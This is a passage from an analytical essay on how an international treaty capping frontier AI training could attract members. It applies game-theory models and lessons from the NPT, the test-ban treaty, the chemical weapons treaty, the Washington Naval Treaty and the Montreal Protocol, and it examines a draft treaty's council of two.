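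His numerical example has five states that pollute the same water. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. In a treaty among the four, the state that proposes the terms cuts its emissions to 0.465 and the other three cut theirs to 0.333 each. If the fifth state joins, it cuts its emissions only to 1.34, but this makes the other states better off, so the proposer can ask the three to cut further, to 0.11 each. The proposer itself emits slightly more than it did in the smaller treaty. Total pollution falls from 3.465 to 2.182, so the broader treaty is also deeper.

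But the fifth state would rather the other four went ahead without it. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty can start until every invited state accepts, a limitation he acknowledges. He therefore answers the worry about watering down, but not Barrett's worry about free-riding.

An AI agreement could tailor its obligations to each country to some extent. A country with no large data centres might only have to report its chip imports, while a leading power might have to admit inspectors. But tailoring requires many separate bargains, as Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. It also would not work for every rule. If a model above a certain size is dangerous wherever it is trained, a looser size cap for one country would undermine the cap for everyone.

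### The record of 211 treaties

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted the states that had ratified it by 2006, controlling for its subject and how long it had been open to ratification.

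In one study, treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no statistically detectable difference. Dispute settlement procedures were associated with 29% more ratifications, and promises of help for developing countries with more than seven times as many. The study concluded that governments need not always weaken a treaty to get more members.

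This is encouraging for AI agreements, but the evidence is not strong. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and they concede that most such clauses may be too weak to deter governments from joining. They also studied only treaties that were successfully negotiated. Governments that disliked inspections may have removed them from the draft or prevented a treaty altogether, and the study would miss the deterrent effect in both cases. They think they probably underestimated how much specific duties deter states.

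The count also gives every ratification the same weight. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases received many more ratifications than the statistical model predicted, but the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly exceed its predicted membership and still fail because a leading AI country stayed out.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a large group of states faces a trade-off between breadth and depth when it makes its first agreement, because the states' preferences differ so much. They do not expect the trade-off in follow-up agreements. A treaty limiting frontier AI would be a first agreement, so their argument suggests that a large group of states negotiating one would face the trade-off.

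### What kind of problem AI is

In Barrett's example of twenty states, each state's restraint makes every state a little safer. Some harms from AI work the same way. If one more country makes its developers test and secure their models, criminals everywhere have somewhat fewer tools for fraud and hacking. Scott Bessent's concern about hackers who work for no state is partly about this kind of harm. For such harms, Barrett's pessimism about membership seems justified, but a small treaty is still worth having, since four members out of twenty produced a fifth of the possible gain in the example.

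Scher and colleagues worry more about extinction, which they think would probably follow if any state built superintelligence. On this view, restraint by nineteen states would probably not prevent extinction if a twentieth built it. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem.

If the cost stays at 3.5 but each state receives a benefit of 20 only when all twenty restrain themselves, no state would want to leave the agreement, because leaving would save it 3.5 and lose it 20. Strictness no longer drives members away, since each state has good reason to accept a strict cap if the others do. But universal racing is stable too, because a state that held back alone would lose 3.5 and gain nothing. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* finds the same two stable outcomes whenever success needs every player, a situation game theorists call a *stag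 hunt*.

Which outcome the states reach depends on how much they trust each other. Restraint is worth trying if a state thinks the chance that all nineteen others will hold back is above 3.5 ÷ 20, or 17.5%. If it judges each of them separately, it must believe each to be about 91% reliable to reach that threshold, because 0.9123<sup>19</sup> is roughly 0.175.

A treaty might help create this trust. In theory, it adds nothing when identical states face a weakest-link problem, according to *The Corona-Pandemic*, an article that applies game theory to epidemics. But the article also describes an experiment in which players who volunteered could form a team if they all confirmed that they wanted to. Each member then proposed a contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to the whole team. The results suggest that such institutions can make a considerable difference even among identical players.

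Cooperation is harder when states are unsure where the danger begins. If they know that catastrophe lies just beyond a certain point, each has a strong reason to help the others stay below it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports work by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showing that uncertainty about this point turns the problem back into a prisoners' dilemma. People in their experiments then rarely cooperated. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. Even groups that received a fairly precise warning did not act cautiously enough. For AI, the highest computation threshold that researchers have proposed is ten thousand times the lowest. The thresholds serve different purposes, so the range does not measure scientific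 uncertainty, but nobody could claim to know the danger point to within 30%.

Trump, David Sacks and Dario Amodei all treat AI at least partly as a race with China. In a race, a country outside the agreement benefits from the members' restraint and also overtakes them, and it may gain a lasting military or economic advantage. An agreement that leaves out a serious competitor can therefore be worse for its members than no agreement, while leaving out a country that could not compete hardly matters.

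The race can be reduced to two players. Say that the United States and China each value a joint pause at 3, continued racing at 0, and winning alone at 5. If one cheats and the other notices in time, both go back to racing. Cheating is then worth 5 multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, and honesty pays as long as the chance of detection is above 40%. If winning alone is worth 30, the chance of detection must be above 90%. In general it must exceed

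1 − (value of the pause ÷ value of winning alone).

So the more decisive governments expect the advantage to be, the better verification has to be. This is a reason to take Sacks's complaint about checking China's promises seriously, even if one dislikes the conclusion he draws from it.

Governments may disagree about which of these problems they face. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no wish to build it first, but one that expects it to bring lasting dominance may well want to. A single capable government with that second belief is enough to create a race for all the others. Judging by what the US and Chinese governments have said so far, a race seems the best description of their relations over frontier AI.

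The AI race has few leading players, which leaves some room for optimism. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reaches a similar view of problems that involve only a few countries, and cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four parties, as a success. A strict agreement between the United States and China would still include the countries that matter most, at least at first. But open weights and better algorithms would steadily increase the number of countries that had to join.

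### Treaties that wait for enough members

A minimum participation clause appears to solve free-riding directly. If the original twenty-state treaty takes effect only when all twenty states have joined, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 16.5, because there is no restraint by others for it to benefit from.

The other states might not really wait for one that refuses to join. If nineteen have ratified and one refuses, the nineteen can sign a new treaty without it and get 15.5 each. The state that refused would then get 19, more than it would have had as a member. In that example, only a minimum of four members is fully credible, because three states would have no reason to go ahead without a fourth. Most real treaties end up with more members than their clauses require. Barrett infers from this that the clauses usually coordinate states that are willing to join and do little to deter free-riders.

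The threat is much more believable when AI resembles a weakest-link problem or a race. Nineteen states would gain nothing by restraining themselves while the twentieth built the dangerous system, so they really would wait for it to join. The clause is therefore most useful for the gravest risks, but it also gives a veto to every state whose membership it requires.

Such vetoes have held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions and takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. They include India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed out of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers did not want to be bound by the test ban unless those three were too.

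The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only if 44 named states ratify it. India objected that this clause put pressure on it to join a treaty it had rejected, and it refused to sign. In 1998, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The United States signed the treaty, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. By 2024, 178 states had ratified, but the treaty still lacked nine of the 44 required ratifications, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023. Even if the other eight states ratified, North Korea alone could keep the treaty from taking effect.

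The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it has not taken effect. Its signatories built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, the only confirmed nuclear test explosions anywhere from 1999 to 2024. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect, and an AI agreement would probably depend on inspections more than a test ban does, because training a model produces no seismic waves for monitoring stations to detect.

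Some treaties have set conditions for taking effect that are easier to meet. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. This avoids naming particular states, but a state with a large enough share could still block the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol's condition was based on shares of industrial countries' emissions, and once the United States refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

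A treaty can also let states waive its conditions for taking effect. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America set demanding conditions but let each state waive them for itself, so it bound most of the region well before Argentina and Brazil were ready in 1994. Waivers are attractive where partial membership does some good. In a race they would defeat the purpose of the conditions, because a country that waived them would hold back while its rival carried on.

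If a treaty capping frontier AI training needed ratification only by the United States and China to take effect, two countries could block it, compared with 44 for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Even two may be too many, since both are among the nine of those 44 countries that have not ratified the test ban.

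## Special rights for countries that already hold the technology

A state has leverage to ask for better terms when a treaty would fail without it. Often that state already has the technology the treaty is meant to control, and wants to keep it, have more of it than others, or decide how the treaty works. Treaties contain four main kinds of unequal terms.

| Unequal term | Example | Who benefits | When it ends |
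|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to keep what others may not have | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 | No date |
| A larger quota | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | The United States and Britain | At the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| More time to comply | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Developing countries | When the extra years run out |
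| More votes or a veto | United Nations Security Council | Five permanent members | Only by an amendment that each of the five can block |

Extra time to comply is the mildest of these rights because it expires and mostly helps poorer states. A veto is the hardest to remove because its holder can usually block the removal.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested in October 1964, just over two years before the cut-off. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

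The two groups exchanged these promises:

- **Article I:** the five will not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help any other state to make them.
- **Article II:** all other parties will not make or acquire them.
- **Article IV:** every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it should do so.
- **Article VI:** every party will negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

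Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a precise rule that states without nuclear weapons may not acquire them, and Article III requires only those states to let international inspectors check their compliance. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament but has no deadline, numerical targets or inspectors, so a nuclear-weapon state can negotiate for decades without result and still argue that it is complying. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but it set no date.

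More than 180 states accepted this bargain because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do too, and the treaty made it easier to trust that they would. George Perkovich, a scholar of nuclear policy, writes in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* that Washington and Moscow also gave other states guarantees against nuclear threats, which helped persuade Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia to sign.

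The NPT now has 191 parties, and India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, though American alliances also gave several capable countries less reason to build a bomb.

The unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were supposed to be open to review. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The treaty is also hard to amend. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board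 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. Even then, it binds only the parties that ratify it.

### India's refusal and its exemption

A few months after India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would keep the peace between Western countries and their rivals but not for India. He objected most to the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in his view made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever. He wrote that India would accept either disarmament or equal security for all countries, but not a permanent division between countries allowed to have nuclear weapons and the rest.

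Singh also gave reasons that concerned security more than fairness. China had attacked India in 1962, tested a bomb two years later, and later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. A government with those neighbours might have refused to disarm under any treaty, so India's case does not prove that the cut-off date kept it out of this one.

India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited its access to nuclear supplies. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Except for the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty, the group eventually barred most nuclear sales to any country that kept some of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. By the 2000s India was short of uranium for its power stations.

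In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister agreed to seek an exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 member countries, adopted it by consensus on 6 September 2008 (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The exception allowed India to buy reactors and fuel for civilian facilities under inspection. In exchange, according to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept stricter inspections of the civilian ones, control its nuclear exports and not pass on the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

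But India did not have to sign the test-ban treaty or stop making material for bombs. Eight of its reactors stayed outside inspection. Perkovich points out that imported fuel for civilian reactors would let India use its own scarce uranium for weapons. India got much of the nuclear trade available to members under the NPT and kept its arsenal.

The deal's supporters had a reasonable case. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American government on it, argued that India had a good record of guarding its nuclear technology, but only because its governments had chosen to. An agreement would give India something to lose if it changed that policy. Inspectors would also gain access to more Indian facilities. India had not tested again by 2024, although Perkovich had worried that stockpiles of foreign fuel would make testing easier.

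The nuclear deal with India made other states less willing to follow the rules. In 2008 a North Korean diplomat demanded a nuclear power plant before his country disarmed. When an American objected that this contradicted the rules, he replied, "You did it for India." An official told Perkovich that at least one government with nuclear ambitions had put off accepting stricter inspections because it resented the deal. China agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that the sale was covered by a commitment it had made before joining the suppliers' group. Arms Control Law's *Nuclear Chickens Come Home to Roost in South Asia* (2013) suggests that the exception for India may also have made China feel freer to bend the rules.

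Several suppliers disliked the deal but did not block it. New Zealand's government said in a statement carried by Scoop that it had pressed for the strongest possible safeguards and then accepted the consensus. Diplomats from smaller countries told Perkovich that they would have resisted if an influential state such as Germany had done so first, but Germany wanted Indian contracts for its companies.

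Perkovich proposed that the suppliers replace the favour to India with published criteria that Pakistan and Israel could also try to meet. The suppliers had not done so when India applied to join their group in 2016. Akram (2016), a former Pakistani ambassador, recounts with approval in *The NSG after Seoul* that China and eleven other countries insisted on discussing criteria for all nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The group ended its meeting without considering India's bid.

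### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on the sentence and that Iran refused to be singled out, particularly after the drafters removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

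The old argument about privilege affected the text well before that final dispute. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the drafters cut or weakened, including criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, language on a successor to the expired American-Russian arms treaty, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The drafters also removed a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But most other states defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test-ban treaty.

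Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the nuclear-weapon states afterwards that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the Iran war and the five states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

None of the three failed conferences collapsed directly over disarmament. Those of 2015 and 2022 broke down over the Middle East and Ukraine. The treaty's duties also continue whether or not a conference produces a document. After 56 years, nearly all the states without nuclear weapons still keep the bargain, though they resent it and have largely lost the ability to make the five nuclear-weapon states do their part.

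### Equal duties on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets no party keep chemical weapons, even if it had them before a certain date. Every party must declare its weapons and destroy them under inspection. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes between them, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

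The convention also spreads power more widely. Its Executive Council has 41 elected members, some of them chosen for the size of their chemical industry, and none has a veto. If one party demands a challenge inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes against it within twelve hours. The country facing inspection cannot take part in that decision, so the United States could avoid an inspection of its territory only if 31 other countries voted to stop it.

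India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and had destroyed all of it by 2009. Singh cited India's membership of the chemical and biological conventions as evidence that it accepts disarmament when the rules are the same for everyone. This is some of the best evidence for the fairness argument, because the same government refused the unequal nuclear treaty and gave up a whole class of weapons under the equal chemical one. But chemical weapons were far less useful to India than nuclear weapons as a defence against China, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice.

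In 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of what they had. They later accepted equal rules for weapons they no longer much wanted, but neither has offered anything similar for nuclear weapons. Equal rules also do not guarantee honesty or full membership. International investigators found that Syria's air force used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention, and Israel has signed it but never ratified it.

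### Unequal navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The three largest navies all had to scrap ships, but Japan's limit was 60% of the American and British limits.

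Japan had asked for 70% because its planners believed that a fleet of that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and that a fleet of 60% probably could not. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60%. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised to build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

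The quota was arguably good for Japan. American industry was so much larger that an unlimited arms race would have left Japan well below 60%, as some Japanese admirals recognised. But many naval officers regarded the ratio as a national humiliation, and a second treaty in 1930 made them angrier. A nationalist shot the prime minister whose government had pushed that treaty through. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and then demanded equal limits for the largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and the quotas lapsed at the end of 1936.

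Resentment was only part of the reason. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted a navy large enough to keep others from interfering in Asia. Even so, the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance that anyone could understand without knowing naval strategy. An AI treaty that gave one country a larger allowance of chips or computation would have the same weakness.

### A council of two

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same cap on training for every member, including the United States and China. But those two countries would have most of the power over how the treaty works.

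They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the technical body that runs inspections, and could overrule that body. Council members would pay the treaty's regular costs. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join the Council later, perhaps including countries that control part of the chip supply, but leave the choice of members to negotiation.

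The privilege would apply even to quite small projects. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, training a 3-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A French company training such a model would have to show its code and data to the inspectors and get both countries' approval, unless the project fell under an exemption for uses such as medicine. American companies would also need a Chinese inspector's approval, but France would have no say over their training runs.

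Challenge inspections show the inequality most clearly. Scher and colleagues model them on the chemical weapons treaty but reverse its voting rule, so that an inspection would need the agreement of the whole Council. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own sites. The two could still check on each other, because the draft gives both of them everything the technical body learns. Other members would have to trust that the two were not covering for each other, or rely on their own spies.

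The Council could also amend the treaty. Other members could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. This departs from the usual rule that an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A member that disliked a change could withdraw, but only by giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

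The proposed Council only slightly resembles the board of the IAEA, to which Scher and colleagues compare it. The IAEA board has 35 members, and some of its seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but no country has a veto. The Council is closer to a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent.

### What the two powers could offer in return

The simplest argument for special rights is that an AI treaty would be nearly useless without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other states control its most valuable industry. The Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. On this view, a treaty that gave them the same vote as everyone else would look fairer but control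 almost nothing, because they would be unlikely to join.

Some writers in countries without such power accept part of this. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues from two decades of UN talks on cyberattacks that states agree on common rules only when the main adversaries take part. It calls for including China because applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models.

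Scher and colleagues also argue that somebody must be able to lower the limits on computation quickly, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. This is easier when fewer states must agree. If each state independently had a 90% chance of accepting a necessary change, the chance that all would accept it would be 81% with two states and only 12% with twenty.

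Majority voting would solve this problem without giving anyone a veto. If fourteen votes out of twenty were enough, the change would pass more than 99% of the time. But Washington and Beijing could not be sure that the others would never outvote them, so the real reason to give them vetoes is that they would insist on having them.

That reason does not justify the draft's power to rewrite every member's basic duties. In an emergency, the technical body could already change the training limits at once for thirty days, and the Council could then make the change permanent. Neither step requires that power. The two countries could keep their vetoes and still let other members decide whether to accept an amendment. This would make the treaty slower to change but much easier for a parliament in Delhi or Brussels to ratify.

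### Why other states might refuse

One part of the fairness argument is a moral objection to turning an accident of timing into a legal right. China became a nuclear-weapon state and India did not because China tested ten years earlier. Defenders of privilege correctly reply that inequality exists with or without a treaty, and that a treaty at least puts some duties on the strong. But Singh's complaint about 1995 still has force, because a country may lose the advantage of having more weapons, and a legal right to them lets it call any challenger a lawbreaker.

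A government that expects the holders of a technology to get special rights has a reason to become a holder before the treaty closes. Indian commentary on AI already shows this thinking. The Indian Express' *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* recalls the founder of India's atomic programme and concludes that only countries that build their own capacity can shape international rules. Another piece in the newspaper, *Trump-Xi bonhomie can’t paper over tensions*, warns that the American-Chinese dialogue on AI could let the two countries set rules for everyone else, and advises India to build its own technology and work with allies.

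The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) raises the more practical objection that the definitions Washington and Beijing agree on for an AI "incident" or a dangerous level of capability could become the standard for the other 191 UN members. The article calls for India to help write these definitions now. It also notes India's long-standing concern that AI rules could freeze the gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

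Even an equal cap could preserve that gap. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before the treaty. American and Chinese companies own the best of these, many of them trained with far more computation than the cap allows, and nobody else could train models as good. The effect would be similar to that of the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. It would be weaker, because anyone can download models only a few months behind the best, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their plan's drawbacks. Even so, a country that has just begun to build data centres would see the treaty as denying it what others already have.

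China makes the same complaint about the United States. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown, the state-run Global Times described it as a plan to widen the American lead and then negotiate a pause from a position of strength, according to The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) argues that a slowdown would make China accept a ceiling just as its advantages in energy begin to matter. It also complains that Europe has no part in the conversation. So a country that is privileged compared with most others can still feel cheated compared with a rival, and China might care less about equal votes on the Council than about when the limits begin.

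The two powers are rivals, and The Tribune expects their competition for markets to limit any collusion and give countries such as India some leverage. Deadlock might hurt other members more than collusion would. If inspectors from both powers must approve a Brazilian training run, either government could delay it during a tariff dispute that doesn't involve Brazil.

The excluded states also have bargaining power. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They think sanctions and access to AI infrastructure would bring the others in. But the offer of access has to be believable, and in June 2026 foreign users briefly lost access to the best American models. India also has the precedent of the NPT, which promised its members help with nuclear energy. Suppliers later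 gave India much the same trade without requiring it to join.

A good compromise would probably give the United States and China vetoes at the start that expire after a set period, perhaps ten years, unless a majority of the other members renew them. The NPT had a similar safeguard until 1995, when its members gave it up in exchange for disarmament promises that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have largely failed to keep.

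Adding Council members would be harder to arrange. If a seat went to any country with a certain share of the world's AI chips, the treaty would reward governments for buying more of them. Electing members by region, or giving seats to countries that supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, would avoid this by letting states gain influence without first building what the treaty is meant to limit.

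## Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

Vetoes and larger quotas may bring in the few states that a treaty cannot do without, but members cannot offer these concessions to everyone. Most countries need some other benefit from joining or a penalty for staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both, and every state eventually joined it.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The most important were CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. As substitutes appeared, these countries moved to a nearly complete phase-out by the end of 1995.

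The parties also had to restrict trade with states that stayed out. *Article 4* of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them by January 1993. Parties also banned imports from non-parties of six kinds of product containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties could exempt a non-party from these restrictions if they found that it was obeying the protocol's limits.

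The same article penalized parties that joined and then refused stricter terms. It treated a party that rejected a later amendment as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment added. For chemicals already on the list, the parties could agree on faster cuts that bound all of them six months later. An AI treaty whose limits need frequent revision could use both methods.

Developing countries that consumed little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, but their commitments were still binding and measurable, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* points out. Even with the extra time, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). India and China, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population,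 made clear they would join only if they received enough money.

In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set its budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million, and added $80 million to cover India and China. They budgeted another $510 million for 1994 to 1996. Rich and developing countries got seven seats each on the fund's committee, and decisions needed a two-thirds majority in each group, so the donors could not dictate how the fund spent their money.

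Membership then rose quickly. The protocol had 163 parties by September 1997 and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. By 2010, all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, according to the International Science Council.

### What made states join

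The OECD judged it "impossible to disaggregate" the effects of the trade rules, the fund and the other inducements, but the order of events gives some clues. The 1987 text already included the trade rules and the ten-year delay, yet few developing countries joined until the fund was added. India and China probably would not have joined without the money.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adaptation to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to the United States and Europe, and the protocol threatened those sales. South Korea joined in 1992, before the parties had banned any product made with CFCs. The threat of a ban was apparently enough, although Korea also had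 the usual reasons to protect the ozone layer.

Economists disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol made its members do anything they would not have done alone. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries' emission cuts in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country pursued its own interest, and that income explained much of the difference between countries. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, studied ratification instead of emissions and rejected free-riding as the reason some states held back.

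These findings are compatible. The first concerns the years when the main participants were rich countries with good reason to act alone, as Sunstein notes of the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The trade rules and the fund were aimed mostly at countries that joined later.

The protocol also made joining cheaper over time by encouraging work on substitutes for CFCs. Dugoua (2021) followed 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates and compared them with similar industrial molecules unrelated to ozone. Patents and scientific articles mentioning the substitutes more than doubled relative to the comparison group. The American manufacturer DuPont had announced in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. No one has yet promised a safe substitute for superintelligence on a similar schedule, though limits on dangerous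 training might push developers towards safer methods.

One side effect of the Montreal Protocol would be worse with AI. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) found that world output of CFCs rose before the negotiations because producers wanted a higher baseline for later cuts. If an AI treaty based each country's allowance on the chips it already had, governments would have the same reason to stockpile chips during negotiations.

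The ten-year delay also let consumption grow in the countries that used it. China's nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled. This did limited harm because both countries had started from a low level per person. But for AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. An AI treaty could safely give a poor country extra years to set up a regulator, but not extra years before it must observe a cap on dangerous training.

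### A penalty for the twenty states

The OECD observed that trade restrictions hurt outsiders more as a treaty grows, because outsiders have fewer states left to trade with. In an example with twenty identical states, when *k* states restrain their AI developers, each of them gets a payoff of *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. Without penalties, only a treaty with four members is stable.

Now suppose that the members restrict trade, so that each outsider loses 0.25 for every member. An outsider gets *k* − 0.25*k*, or 0.75*k*. If it joins, the treaty has *k* + 1 members and it gets (*k* + 1) − 3.5, or *k* − 2.5. Joining breaks even when

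0.75*k* = *k* − 2.5, so *k* = 10.

With four members, an outsider gets 3 and would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With ten members, it gets 7.5 either way. With eleven, it gets 8.25 by staying out and 8.5 by joining, so it joins, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. Once all twenty have joined, each gets 16.5 and would get only 14.25 by leaving.

Membership therefore tends either to stay near four or to become universal. A treaty with eight members would shrink, because each of them would do better outside, while one with twelve would keep growing. Once all twenty countries have joined, there is nobody left to penalise, so the restrictions cause no losses.

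If the treaty stays at four members, however, the penalty reduces the twenty states' combined payoff from 66 to 50. Trade restrictions by a small group can thus leave the world worse off than the group's restraint alone would have.

A heavier penalty lowers the number of members needed for membership to start growing. If each outsider loses *p* for every member, joining breaks even at 2.5 ÷ *p* members.

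| Outsider's loss per member | Members needed for joining to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25, more than there are |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.625 | 4 |

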